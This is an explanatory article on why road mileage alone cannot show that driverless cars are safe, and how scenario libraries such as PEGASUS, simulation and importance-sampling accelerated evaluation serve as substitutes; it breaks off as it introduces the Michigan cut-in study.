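# Simulation, scenario libraries and accelerated evaluation as substitutes for road mileage in testing driverless cars

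## Why can a driverless car's safety not be shown by test driving alone?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is on. It steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road, and decides when to change lanes or let another vehicle in. A car with an ADS is commonly called a driverless car, even if it has a driver's seat for when a person wants to drive. Developers build an ADS for specific conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi that works only in the centre of one city has a small ODD, and a truck that drives itself only on motorways has a different one.

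How safe a driverless car must be is partly a political question, and the usual standard is a comparison with human drivers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the risk from an automated driving system is unreasonable when it exceeds the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the system's operational design domain. So someone has to measure the risk, or at least establish an upper bound on it, before the car goes into service.

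Developers gather evidence of safety in three ways. They drive prototypes on public roads, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. They stage encounters on closed tracks, where everyone involved knows it is a test. They also run the driving software, sometimes with some of the real hardware, in a computer simulation of roads and traffic. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, engineers can repeat an encounter exactly, and computers can run many encounters at once, day and night. How much engineers learn from simulation depends on how closely it resembles real roads and traffic.

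The evidence then goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A new United Nations regulation on automated driving relies on safety cases. According to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer uses the safety case under the draft regulation to show that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards it found, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026).

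Showing that a driverless car is safe by test driving alone would take too many miles. Miles on real roads still seem like the best evidence, since using them doesn't require trusting a model.

### The rule of three

If a fleet completes its test miles without a death, its developer can rule out only death rates high enough to make a death-free record unlikely. The developer cannot conclude that the rate is zero, because a fleet with a low but nonzero death rate would usually have the same record.

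Let *p* be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of *p* if it would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

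Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three: zero events in *n* miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate per mile.

The same rule also gives the number of miles a test needs. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before its developer could say, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do.

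Shorter records without a death show little about how safe a car is. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on a rate when no events have been observed, the fleet's death rate could have been as high as roughly 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human figure. It could also have been far lower than the human figure.

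The 95% confidence level is a choice that varies between fields. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million, while 99% would raise it to about 420 million. Even a safe ADS could easily fail the test. One exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and it would have to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance.

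### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is the study's most lenient case because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Real cars will eventually have fatal crashes, so *Driving to safety* also calculates how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

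The precision of an estimated fatality rate depends on how many deaths it is based on. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

To show an improvement, the fleet must drive far enough for its rate to stand clear of the human one. Kalra and Paddock suppose that the true rate is 20% lower than people's, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. They ask for 95% confidence and for 80% power, meaning that a car which really is that much safer should pass the test four times out of five. The formula is

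*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*))²,

where *H* is the human rate per mile, *λ* is the car's, and the two numbers in the bracket come from the normal distribution and stand for the confidence and the power. The answer is a little over 11 billion miles. About 99 people would die along the way, against roughly 124 if human drivers had covered the same distance.

The same paper also gives a lower answer to this last question, 5 billion miles or 225 years. The formula behind that answer omits statistical power, so a car 20% safer than human drivers would fail the test half the time. The figure to use is 11 billion miles, which appears in the summary tables of both the final journal edition of September 2016 and the version Kalra and Paddock published through RAND.

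To convert miles into years, the study assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would be larger than any known test fleet at the time and would cover about 22 million miles a year.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
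| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The requirements in the right-hand columns are much easier to meet, but inferring a death rate from a crash rate requires an assumption about how the two are related. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death, and that ratio may not hold for an ADS. An ADS might crash less often than people do and still, on rare occasions, make a fatal mistake that few people would make.

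Smaller improvements take far longer to demonstrate. If the car were 5% safer than people, the last test would take 215 billion miles, nearly 10,000 years for the imaginary fleet. (Bayesian statisticians reply that evidence from outside the test drive ought to count too, which would bring such figures down.)

Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, which makes test driving look more practical than it is. They cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts it at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so the study's benchmark is still about right. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a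 rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that held, the distance a driverless car would have to cover without a death would grow from 275 million to about 303 million miles, because a lower human death rate takes more miles to match.

### The German figures and the approval trap

German statistics lead to a similar conclusion. Police there recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving in 2012, or one per 210 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a test without a fatal accident would have to cover 630 million kilometres to show that an ADS is at least as safe as human drivers. If the ADS is in fact twice as safe, a test with an even chance of showing that it is safer would have to cover at least 2.1 billion kilometres, with about five fatal accidents expected. This is well below 11 billion miles mainly because a twofold improvement in safety is much easier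 to detect than a 20% improvement. For comparison, Daimler reported 36 million test kilometres for a new Mercedes E-Class.

The test distance required also depends on where the system is designed to drive. German motorways are safer than other roads, with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, so a system for motorways only would need 6.62 billion kilometres of testing on the same assumptions. Motorway driving therefore needs the longest test, even though it is in many ways the easiest kind to automate.

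Conventional cars avoid this problem because they have a human driver. A manufacturer's test drivers try a limited set of situations, and everyone assumes that if they can control the car in those, other licensed drivers will manage in the untested ones. The driving licence supports that assumption, and so does what a licensed adult has learned outside any driving test, through years on the road as a pedestrian and passenger and a lifetime of living among other people and learning to anticipate what they will do. Without a human driver, the short list of test situations is no longer justified. Machines have no equivalent of the driving licence, which leaves only accident statistics, and these cover billions of kilometres.

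Approving a driverless car by the traditional method would require more test driving than is feasible, a problem German engineers call the "approval trap". *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) gives this problem as the reason for testing by scenario instead of by distance.

Nuremberg has run an underground line without drivers, but automated trains do not show how to prove that a driverless car is safe. Trains have the track to themselves, and external monitoring keeps them apart, whereas a driverless car shares the road with anyone who happens to be there.

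### Software changes and miles after release

A bigger fleet could drive the required miles sooner. Ten thousand cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 11 billion in about five years. Two difficulties would remain even with a fleet that size.

One reason is that the car's software changes during testing. The rule of three assumes the same chance of a death in every mile, which is reasonable for one version of the software but doubtful across several. Developers change the code when testing reveals a fault, so the miles already driven were driven by an earlier version. Kalra and Paddock note that performance will change over a test that lasts years, "hopefully for the better", and that this may mean proof takes still more miles.

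Suppose that the 100-car fleet gets new software once a month, so each version drives about 1.8 million miles. If no version ever kills anybody, the fleet will have driven 275 million miles without a death after 12.5 years. Strictly, though, only the current version's miles count, and the rule of three allows the developer to claim only that this version causes fewer than about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

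Discarding the old mileage after every update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the system unchanged and engineers have good reasons to think that much of what they learned still applies. But a small change can affect parts of the system far from where it was made, so a developer who wants to carry over the old record has to argue that the new version is at least as safe in every respect that matters. The evidence for that comes from rerunning tests. A developer who updates a fleet's software every few weeks therefore already relies on evidence other than mileage, even if the developer talks only about miles.

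The other difficulty is timing, because the cheapest way to accumulate hundreds of millions of miles is to put the cars into service and charge passengers for rides. Driverless fleets have been doing this for some years, although Zipper, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), argues that the matter remains unsettled. These miles cannot justify the decision to release the cars, because they are driven after that decision is made. If an ADS were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would kill about 30 people in its first 275 million miles, and the statistics would reveal the danger only through the harm that testing was supposed to prevent.

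RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes follow-up work by Kalra and David Groves, who found that releasing cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it is less useful to a developer who does not yet know whether the car is better than a human driver, because the benefit depends on that. Miles driven after release are still useful because they can confirm or overturn an earlier judgement about safety. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the UN draft calls for monitoring after deployment alongside a valid safety case. But the safety case has to come before those miles are driven, so it must rest on other evidence.

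### What can stand in for the miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, and listed accelerated testing, simulation and scenario testing among the candidates. They doubted that even these would establish a car's safety before release. Developers now rely heavily on three substitutes for road mileage, each of which reduces the miles needed but depends on an assumption that plain test driving does not require.

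A scenario library is a database of scenarios, which describe how short stretches of traffic unfold over time. Engineers draw test cases from it, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van. This saves miles because they can test these situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. But the developer has to assume that the library contains the kinds of situation that matter, and that a car that passes the chosen cases would also cope with those in between.

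Accelerated evaluation estimates the crash rate on ordinary roads by testing the car mostly in dangerous encounters, then correcting for how much more often these occur in the test than in real traffic. The correction depends on an estimate of how often they occur in real traffic, which is hard to make because they are rare.

In resimulation, engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with different driving software. This makes old test miles partly reusable after a software update. But if the new software brakes where the old software did not, the recording does not show what the driver behind would have done next. The engineers must either assume that other road users would have behaved as they did in the recording or rely on a model of how they would have reacted.

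## How does a scenario library turn traffic into test cases?

Engineers fill a scenario library with recorded traffic, crash reports and their own knowledge of what can go wrong. PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019, developed a method for turning this material into tests for one kind of automated driving on one kind of road. Its successor projects have extended the method to city driving.

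### PEGASUS and its motorway function

The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy funded PEGASUS, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated it. The 17 partners included five carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen), the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, six smaller engineering firms and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The project cost about 34.5 million euros, including 16.3 million in subsidies, according to Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function*. Before PEGASUS, each manufacturer used its own approval procedure. The partners wanted one that would judge every vehicle by the same criteria, according to DLR's *PEGASUS* page.

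They asked how well an automated vehicle has to perform and how anyone can verify that it performs that well consistently. Test driving alone could not answer the second question. Steininger (2019), in *How safe is safe enough*, estimated that it would take 6.14 billion kilometres of driving to show half the human risk on German motorways.

To keep the problem manageable, the partners chose a single example, a "highway chauffeur" for motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. It follows other cars through stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes, brakes in emergencies and avoids collisions. It is a Level 3 system on the car industry's scale of automation, so it does all the driving while it is on, and the person at the wheel may look away but has to take over when prompted. Its operational design domain (ODD) excluded bad weather and joining or leaving the motorway.

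The requirements came from laws, standards and a principle set by a German government ethics commission in 2017, that automated driving should do less harm overall than human driving. Turning these into a specification exposed assumptions that hold only when a person is driving. An early draft had the car recognise a breakdown on the hard shoulder by its warning triangle, although the stranded driver may not have put one out. It also had the car infer a wet road partly from the driver switching on the wipers, which the driver will not do when the car is driving itself. Both examples are from the final report by Speh, Brade and colleagues on Bosch's share of the work in *PEGASUS*.

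### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Lawyers, traffic researchers and simulation engineers all have to use the same library but need different amounts of detail, so PEGASUS described each scenario at three levels.

A functional scenario is a description in words. In one of the project's examples, the car under test, or ego vehicle, approaches a slow-moving traffic jam in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. The road curves, the posted speed limit is 100 km/h, and it is raining in summer. Anyone can read this description and judge whether the scenario belongs in the library, but it can't be run in a simulator.

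A logical scenario replaces a verbal description with parameters and gives each one a range. In one example, the lanes are 2 to 4 metres wide and the curve has a radius of 600 to 900 metres. The traffic jam moves at 0 to 30 km/h, and the ego vehicle approaches at 80 to 130 km/h from 50 to 300 metres away. Raindrop size ranges from 20 to 100 micrometres.

A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as a lane width of 3 metres, a curve radius of 700 metres, a jam moving at 30 km/h, and an ego vehicle 200 metres from the jam travelling at 100 km/h. A simulator can run this scenario, which becomes a test case when engineers add pass and fail criteria.

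A few functional scenarios are enough to describe motorway driving, but each logical scenario contains an unlimited number of concrete ones, because a speed or a distance can take any value in its range. The library therefore stores mainly logical scenarios. A list of concrete scenarios could never be finished, and a car tuned to a published list might fail on a slightly different case.

### The six-layer model

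The six-layer model gives engineers a common checklist for describing a stretch of road. Without one, two engineers describing the same stretch will leave out different things. The model began with four layers in a doctoral thesis and grew to six during PEGASUS. Scholtes and colleagues then revised it for towns, and the table follows their version.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Example on a motorway |
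|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Course of the road, lanes, permanent signs and markings | A three-lane curve with a 100 km/h sign |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, street lamps, guardrails | A guardrail along the central reservation |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered or temporary markings | Yellow lane lines laid over the white ones |
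| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, loose objects | A car cutting in from the left |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy road surface | Heavy rain at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, network coverage, the state of signals | A radio warning of a jam ahead |

The sorting rules have to cover awkward cases. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands beside the road, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current color is in layer 6.

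Scholtes and colleagues compare the first three layers to the board of a board game and the fourth to the pieces on it. Keeping the layers separate lets engineers change one thing at a time. A team testing only the software that plans the car's path can leave out the weather and the roadside, while a team testing cameras needs both. The model covers only what an observer could see or measure, not what road users intend or what the car ought to do, so the car's expected behaviour has to come from the requirements.

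### Turning recordings into logical scenarios

Recorded drives and crash reports enter the library for different reasons, and a test result means something different depending on the test's source. If engineers rebuild a crash caused by a human driver and the automated car avoids it, that counts as evidence that the car is better than people. If the car crashes too, it has done no worse than the person did. But in a near miss that human drivers usually get through without crashing, a failure counts against the car. Speh and colleagues worked through these cases separately because a pass rate alone would combine them.

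Other dangers arise only when a machine is driving. A shadow or an odd reflection that no human driver would notice might make an automated car brake hard. Searching recordings of human driving for dangerous moments will not reveal such cases, because they caused no danger when a human was driving. Engineers have to derive them from what they know about the sensors and software.

*Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, describes how the PEGASUS database processes recordings. The owner of a recording first converts it to a common format with standard signal names and coordinate systems. The database checks the format, indexes the file and records who may use it. It then calculates quantities that the sensors did not measure directly, such as the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither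 changed speed or direction.

Next, software calculates how likely each moment of the drive is to show each type of scenario. Where the likelihood of a cut-in is high, the software copies that snippet. This step is needed most for long recordings, in which hours of uneventful driving surround a few useful seconds. The partners developed the algorithms together because a shared library is of little use if one company marks the start of a cut-in when the car first touches the lane marking and another when the car is fully across.

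The software then groups the snippets into logical scenarios. Each snippet gives only one gap and one speed difference, but thousands of them show how often different values occur. Engineers have to keep the values from each snippet together. If drivers who cut in slowly tend to leave more room, sampling speeds and gaps separately would produce slow, tight cut-ins far more often than they occur in real traffic.

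In the last step, engineers select parameter combinations and write them as test specifications in OpenSCENARIO, a file format that many traffic simulators can read. They add each scenario's exposure (how often it occurs), severity (how bad the harm would be) and controllability (how well a human driver would cope).

A recording car measures the distance to other vehicles from its own position, so its data might show a truck staying 30 metres ahead. If a simulator replayed those distances, the truck would stay 30 metres ahead even while the car under test braked to a halt. Engineers therefore convert the relative distances into paths over the ground, so the car under test can change how the encounter ends.

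### One cut-in, from words to a single test

The main example in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) is the cut-in. The ego vehicle follows another car in the right-hand lane. A third car approaches in the left-hand lane, overtakes the ego vehicle and moves into the space in front of it.

Hungar turns this into a logical scenario by dividing it into stages and giving each its own ranges. At the start, the ego vehicle and the car it is following both travel at 22 metres per second, or 79 km/h. The overtaking car is 1 to 45 metres per second faster, so its top speed is about 240 km/h, which some drivers do reach on German motorways. It starts to cross the lane marking 2 to 20 seconds later. By then it can be from 2 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle to 5 metres per second slower, and the gap between them is 1 to 10 metres. It is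 halfway across the marking after another 0.5 to 4 seconds.

For a single test, take a car that cuts in 9 metres ahead at 18 metres per second, which is 4 slower than the ego vehicle, and then holds its speed. If the ego vehicle does nothing, it will hit the other car after 9/4 = 2.25 seconds. If it starts to brake after a delay of *t* seconds, the steady deceleration that just avoids a collision is

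*b* = *v*² / (2(*g* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the closing speed and *g* the gap. With a delay of one second, *b* is 16/(2 × 5) = 1.6 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. With a delay of two seconds it is 8, close to the hardest braking that most cars can manage on a dry road. In this test, then, one extra second of delay separates an ordinary encounter from an emergency.

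At the edge of the ranges, whether the cars collide no longer depends on the ADS. If the gap is 1 metre and the other car is 5 metres per second slower, they collide in a fifth of a second, and the ego vehicle would have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared to avoid it, even if it reacted instantly. Failing such a test is weak evidence about the software, but the test might still be worth running to see whether the car brakes hard enough to soften the impact.

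Hungar uses the same two parameters to show which cut-ins matter most. He calculates each scenario's risk by multiplying its exposure, the probability that the car fails to avoid an accident, and the severity of the result, then adds the products to get the total risk. The tightest and slowest cut-ins are the most likely to end in a crash, but they are the rarest. In his illustration, which holds severity constant, the risk is greatest at a gap of about 9 metres and a speed difference of about 4 metres per second, the values in the test above. A developer who tested only the most extreme cases would miss the ones that contribute most to the total risk.

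### The growth in the number of cases

An obvious way to test a logical scenario is to pick a few values for each parameter and run every combination. Five parameters might be enough to describe the cut-in: the ego vehicle's speed, the speed difference, the gap, the duration of the lane change and the distance to the car in front. With ten values for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. At ten seconds each, they take a million seconds of simulated time, or about eleven and a half days.

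With ten parameters, as in the project's own version of the traffic jam scenario above, there are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, combinations, and the simulated time is about 3,200 years. Ten thousand simulations running side by side at normal speed would need nearly four months to cover this one logical scenario for one version of the software.

Ten values per parameter is also coarse. It means testing the gap in steps of a metre, which would miss a fault that appears only between 4.2 and 4.6 metres. Doubling the number of values for all ten parameters multiplies the number of cases by 1,024.

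PEGASUS therefore searched the ranges instead of testing every combination of values. A program varies the parameters, measures how close each run came to an accident, and uses the results to choose the next run. According to Steininger, the simulations were meant to find safety violations and the worst cases, trace the borders of the regions where violations occur, and report how much of the range had been covered. In the cut-in example, most runs would fall near the boundary between gaps the car can handle and gaps it cannot, with few where there is plenty of room. The saving depends on the car's behaviour changing fairly smoothly from one value to the next, because if the software fails only at one isolated combination, nearby runs won't help the search find it.

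Engineers can also group scenarios that demand the same skill from the car and test one representative of each group. Speh and colleagues recommend that engineers check the groups by using the left-out scenarios when they later vary the tests. If the car fails one of them, both the car and the grouping are in doubt, because the scenarios were evidently not equivalent.

People add some cases to the library by hand, including tests that regulations or consumer ratings already prescribe, such as those in the UN regulation on steering systems. To design test tracks, Bosch looked for the most demanding version of each scenario, reasoning that equipment able to stage it could also stage the milder ones. This works for equipment but would be a poor way to choose tests for the car, because a car that brakes correctly for an obvious emergency may still misjudge a mild one.

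### From simulation to the road

PEGASUS gave simulation, the proving ground and the public road different work. In simulation, engineers ran the driving function through all the logical scenarios. They then took selected cases, especially critical ones, to a proving ground and staged them with a complete car. Remotely guided vehicles played the surrounding traffic, and a soft dummy car on a moving platform stood in where a collision was likely. The engineers fed measurements from these runs back into the simulator and compared the two results. (How close they have to be is a separate problem.)

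On public roads the testers followed guidelines on route, weather and time of day, but they did not try to reproduce scenarios from the library. They were looking for what Steininger's slides call "surprises". Anything new went into the database and became material for further tests. Even a few thousand kilometres are useful for this, because they can reveal gaps in the library.

Collisions alone don't show whether a car has passed a test. A collision might be entirely another driver's fault, and a car can avoid one by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. PEGASUS judged each test in four stages, checked them moment by moment and combined the results. A car could miss some of the criteria and still pass. In one of Steininger's examples, a run passes despite failing two of the four stages.

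Bosch proposed also asking whether the car had helped to cause the danger. Its engineers distinguished between reacting badly to an existing danger, creating one directly (for instance, by changing lanes into another car's safety distance) and failing to drive with foresight (for instance, by not slowing in time for the end of a jam). Foresight was the hardest to judge. When a car in the right-hand lane catches up with a truck and another car is approaching fast on the left, either driver could defuse the situation early by speeding up or slowing down, but if both slow down they may be no better off. The partners decided they could not develop a full measure of causation in the time left.

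The results then went into a safety argument, which linked each of them to a goal such as doing better than human drivers. The argument gave reasons for thinking that the method was a suitable way to test a car, but some of the partners took it to show that a particular car was safe. Anyone applying the method to a real car would still have to supply the evidence for that car.

### What PEGASUS delivered and what it left open

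By the end of the project, the partners had a method for assessing Level 3 motorway functions and a working example of the tools. Bosch contributed simulated radars and cameras with some of the limitations of real ones, including restricted fields of view and an inability to detect objects hidden behind others. The project's way of describing scenarios also entered the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car has broken.

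The partners discussed several ways to express an automated car's safety as a single figure, which would have answered their first question, but concluded that none would work. Speh and colleagues say this was because nobody could guarantee that the set of scenarios was complete or determine how often a given concrete scenario occurs. Without those frequencies, engineers cannot convert test results into accidents per kilometre or compare them with accident statistics. Bosch also had to drop a planned analysis of which parameters affect safety most, because it needed the single safety figure.

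More recordings would not fully solve the problem of frequencies, because an automated car changes the traffic around it. If it keeps the legal following distance more strictly than people do, it leaves more room in front, and more drivers will probably cut in. Recordings of human drivers would then understate how often cut-ins happen. The automated car's extra braking might even cause rear-end collisions between other cars further back in the queue. Speh and colleagues doubted that anyone could investigate all such effects in advance.

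Their report describes how the method could mislead its users. Engineers might simplify a crash when they reconstruct it, so that the car passes an easier test than the one the human driver faced. They might suspect a weakness in the ADS and never follow it up. Or they might write a scenario that fails to trigger the weakness it was written to expose. If such errors make the risk look smaller than it is, the method would systematically accept unsafe cars, according to the report. Bosch suggested checking for the last error by running the scenario on a system with a known weakness to see whether the scenario reveals it.

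The choice between simulation and physical testing also remained partly a matter of judgement. Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, working for Bosch, designed a procedure to pick the cheapest adequate test set-up for each case. The procedure needed a measure of how valid a simulation or sensor model is, and none was available.

Bosch left handovers from the car to the driver out of its catalogue of driving situations because misunderstandings between the two raise different problems. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) studied handovers separately, in driving tests on motorways around Cologne and Bonn, to see how traffic density affects drivers taking over.

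PEGASUS did not claim to have solved the statistical problem. Steininger concluded that valid statistical proof of the expected safety is impossible before a system goes on sale, and that manufacturers would have to keep monitoring and improving the system afterwards.

### Into the cities, and other countries' libraries

Two German projects continued the work. VV Methods (VVM) dealt with the method and the safety argument, and SET Level built the simulation architecture. According to Galbas, VVM had 23 partners and was scheduled to run from July 2019 to June 2023. It focused on cars that drive themselves in cities without relying on a person to take over.

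Cities add pedestrians, cyclists, junctions and parked vehicles, and a car may have to deal with several at once. The motorway version of the six-layer model had no explicit place for buildings, although a building at a corner can hide a child from the car's sensors. As part of VVM, Scholtes and colleagues therefore gave roadside structures their own layer and moved permanent signs and markings into the first layer.

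To deal with the larger number of possibilities, VVM started from the ODD instead of the recordings. Engineers break the ODD down into a minimal set of non-overlapping logical scenarios that together represent it well enough. They use the same set to look for hazards, specify how the car should behave and plan the tests. PEGASUS had used scenarios mainly to test a finished function, but VVM also uses them to guide the function's design, so engineers can find a hazard before anyone has written the software.

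Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, make stronger claims than PEGASUS did. They state that their approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove the safety" of an automated driving system, and that they have a formal proof that it can generate a sufficiently complete model of the ODD. Even with such a proof, only observation can show whether the model matches a real city. The paper therefore includes a check during validation that no unknown scenario turns up, though the value of that check depends on how long and how widely the engineers look. Galbas and colleagues also expect that a significant number of real-world tests will still be needed.

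Other countries built their own methods and libraries over the same years. A timeline by Zlocki (2019) shows Japan's SAKURA project running from 2018 to 2021 and the European project HEADSTART from 2019 to 2021. Britain has a library called Safety Pool, France has ADScene, and the Dutch research organisation TNO has StreetWise. The EU's SUNRISE project has worked on a common framework for safety assurance, and the international standard ISO 34502 sets out a procedure for evaluating safety by scenario.

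A manufacturer that sells the same car in several countries would benefit if these libraries were interchangeable. That requires agreement on file formats and on definitions, such as when a lane change becomes a cut-in. The 17 PEGASUS partners had settled such definitions only among themselves. In June 2024, Galbas and colleagues still listed harmonised scenario databases as future work and called for a joint effort on standard formats and quality measures.

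## How does oversampling dangerous encounters shorten a test without biasing the result?

The PEGASUS partners gave up on a single safety figure partly because they could not say how often each concrete scenario occurs. If engineers do have those frequencies for one kind of encounter, such as a cut-in, they could draw cut-ins at random in their natural proportions, simulate each one and count the crashes. This method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, has the same weakness as test driving, because almost every run is uneventful. With importance sampling, engineers draw dangerous encounters far more often than they occur on the road, then count each crash as a fraction of a crash to correct for the oversampling.

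For example, suppose 1% of cut-ins happen on ice, but half of the 1,000 runs in a test are icy. Each icy run counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a run, and each dry run as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 runs. If the car crashes in 50 icy runs and one dry run, the weighted total is 50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 = 2.98 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, or about 0.3%. Without the weights, the estimated crash rate would be 5.1%.

### The crash probability as an average

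Let *x* stand for everything random about an encounter, such as the gap and the speeds. The naturalistic distribution *f*(*x*) gives the probability of each value in ordinary traffic. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in encounter *x* and 0 if it does not. The crash probability *p* is then the average of *I* over ordinary traffic:

*p* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Plain simulation estimates this average from *n* random runs. The estimate's standard error, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*), so the number of runs needed for a given relative precision is proportional to 1/*p*.

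Now let engineers draw encounters from another distribution, *q*(*x*), which they are free to choose. Multiplying and dividing by *q* inside the integral leaves its value unchanged:

*p* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

Each encounter *x* has the weight *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). So *p* is also the average of *I* × *w* over encounters drawn from *q*, and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by *n*. It is unbiased, which means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times, the results would average out at *p*. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives the one condition, which is that *q* must be above zero wherever a crash can really happen, because weighting cannot correct for encounters that the test can never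 draw.

Any *q* that meets this condition gives the right answer on average, but some need far more runs than others. The squared standard error, as a fraction of *p*², is

(1/*n*) × (E[*I* *w*²]/*p*² − 1),

where E is the average over draws from *q*. Because the weights are squared, a few large ones can dominate this expression. It is small when many runs crash and the crashes have similar weights.

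### A one-in-a-million crash

Suppose a single number *X* measures the danger of an encounter and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the car crashes when *X* exceeds 13.8. The probability of a crash is then *p* = e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. To estimate *p* with a standard error of 10% of its value, plain simulation needs 100/*p* runs, or about 100 million, and only about 100 of them end in a crash.

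If the engineers draw *X* from an exponential distribution with mean 13.8 instead, 37% of the runs crash. The weight is

*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*) / [(1/13.8) e^(−*x*/13.8)] = 13.8 e^(−0.9275*x*).

A crash right at the threshold has a weight of about 1/26,000, and one at *X* = 20 has a weight of about 1/8,000,000, because such extreme encounters are much rarer in real traffic. With these weights, the error formula gives E[*I* *w*²]/*p*² ≈ 19.5. A 10% standard error therefore takes 100 × (19.5 − 1), or about 1,850 runs. Plain simulation needs around 53,000 times as many for the same precision.

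### Searching for a sampling distribution

In a real test, testers don't know in advance where the crashes begin, so they have to find a good *q*. The ideal *q* would contain only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single run would be enough to determine it, but testers would need to know *p* already to write that distribution down.

In the cross-entropy method, engineers choose a family of usable distributions, such as all exponentials, and search for the member closest to the ideal distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the ideal distribution, of the logarithm of the ideal density divided by *q*. The closest exponential is the one whose mean equals the average danger among crashes, with each crash weighted as above. In the example that average is 14.8, and sampling with this mean also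 takes about 1,850 runs.

The search needs some crashes to start from, and a small first batch would contain none, so engineers usually begin with a milder event. In the example, they could start with the most dangerous tenth of ordinary encounters, where *X* is above 2.3 and averages 3.3. If they then drew from an exponential with mean 3.3, the top tenth would lie above 7.6 and have a weighted mean of 8.6. When they draw from an exponential with that mean, a fifth of the draws are crashes, so the next update can use those crashes and gives a mean of 14.8.

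### Cut-ins in Ann Arbor

A University of Michigan team brought the method to driverless cars. In an earlier study, they adjusted the sampling distribution by hand. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2016) used cross-entropy to find it automatically.

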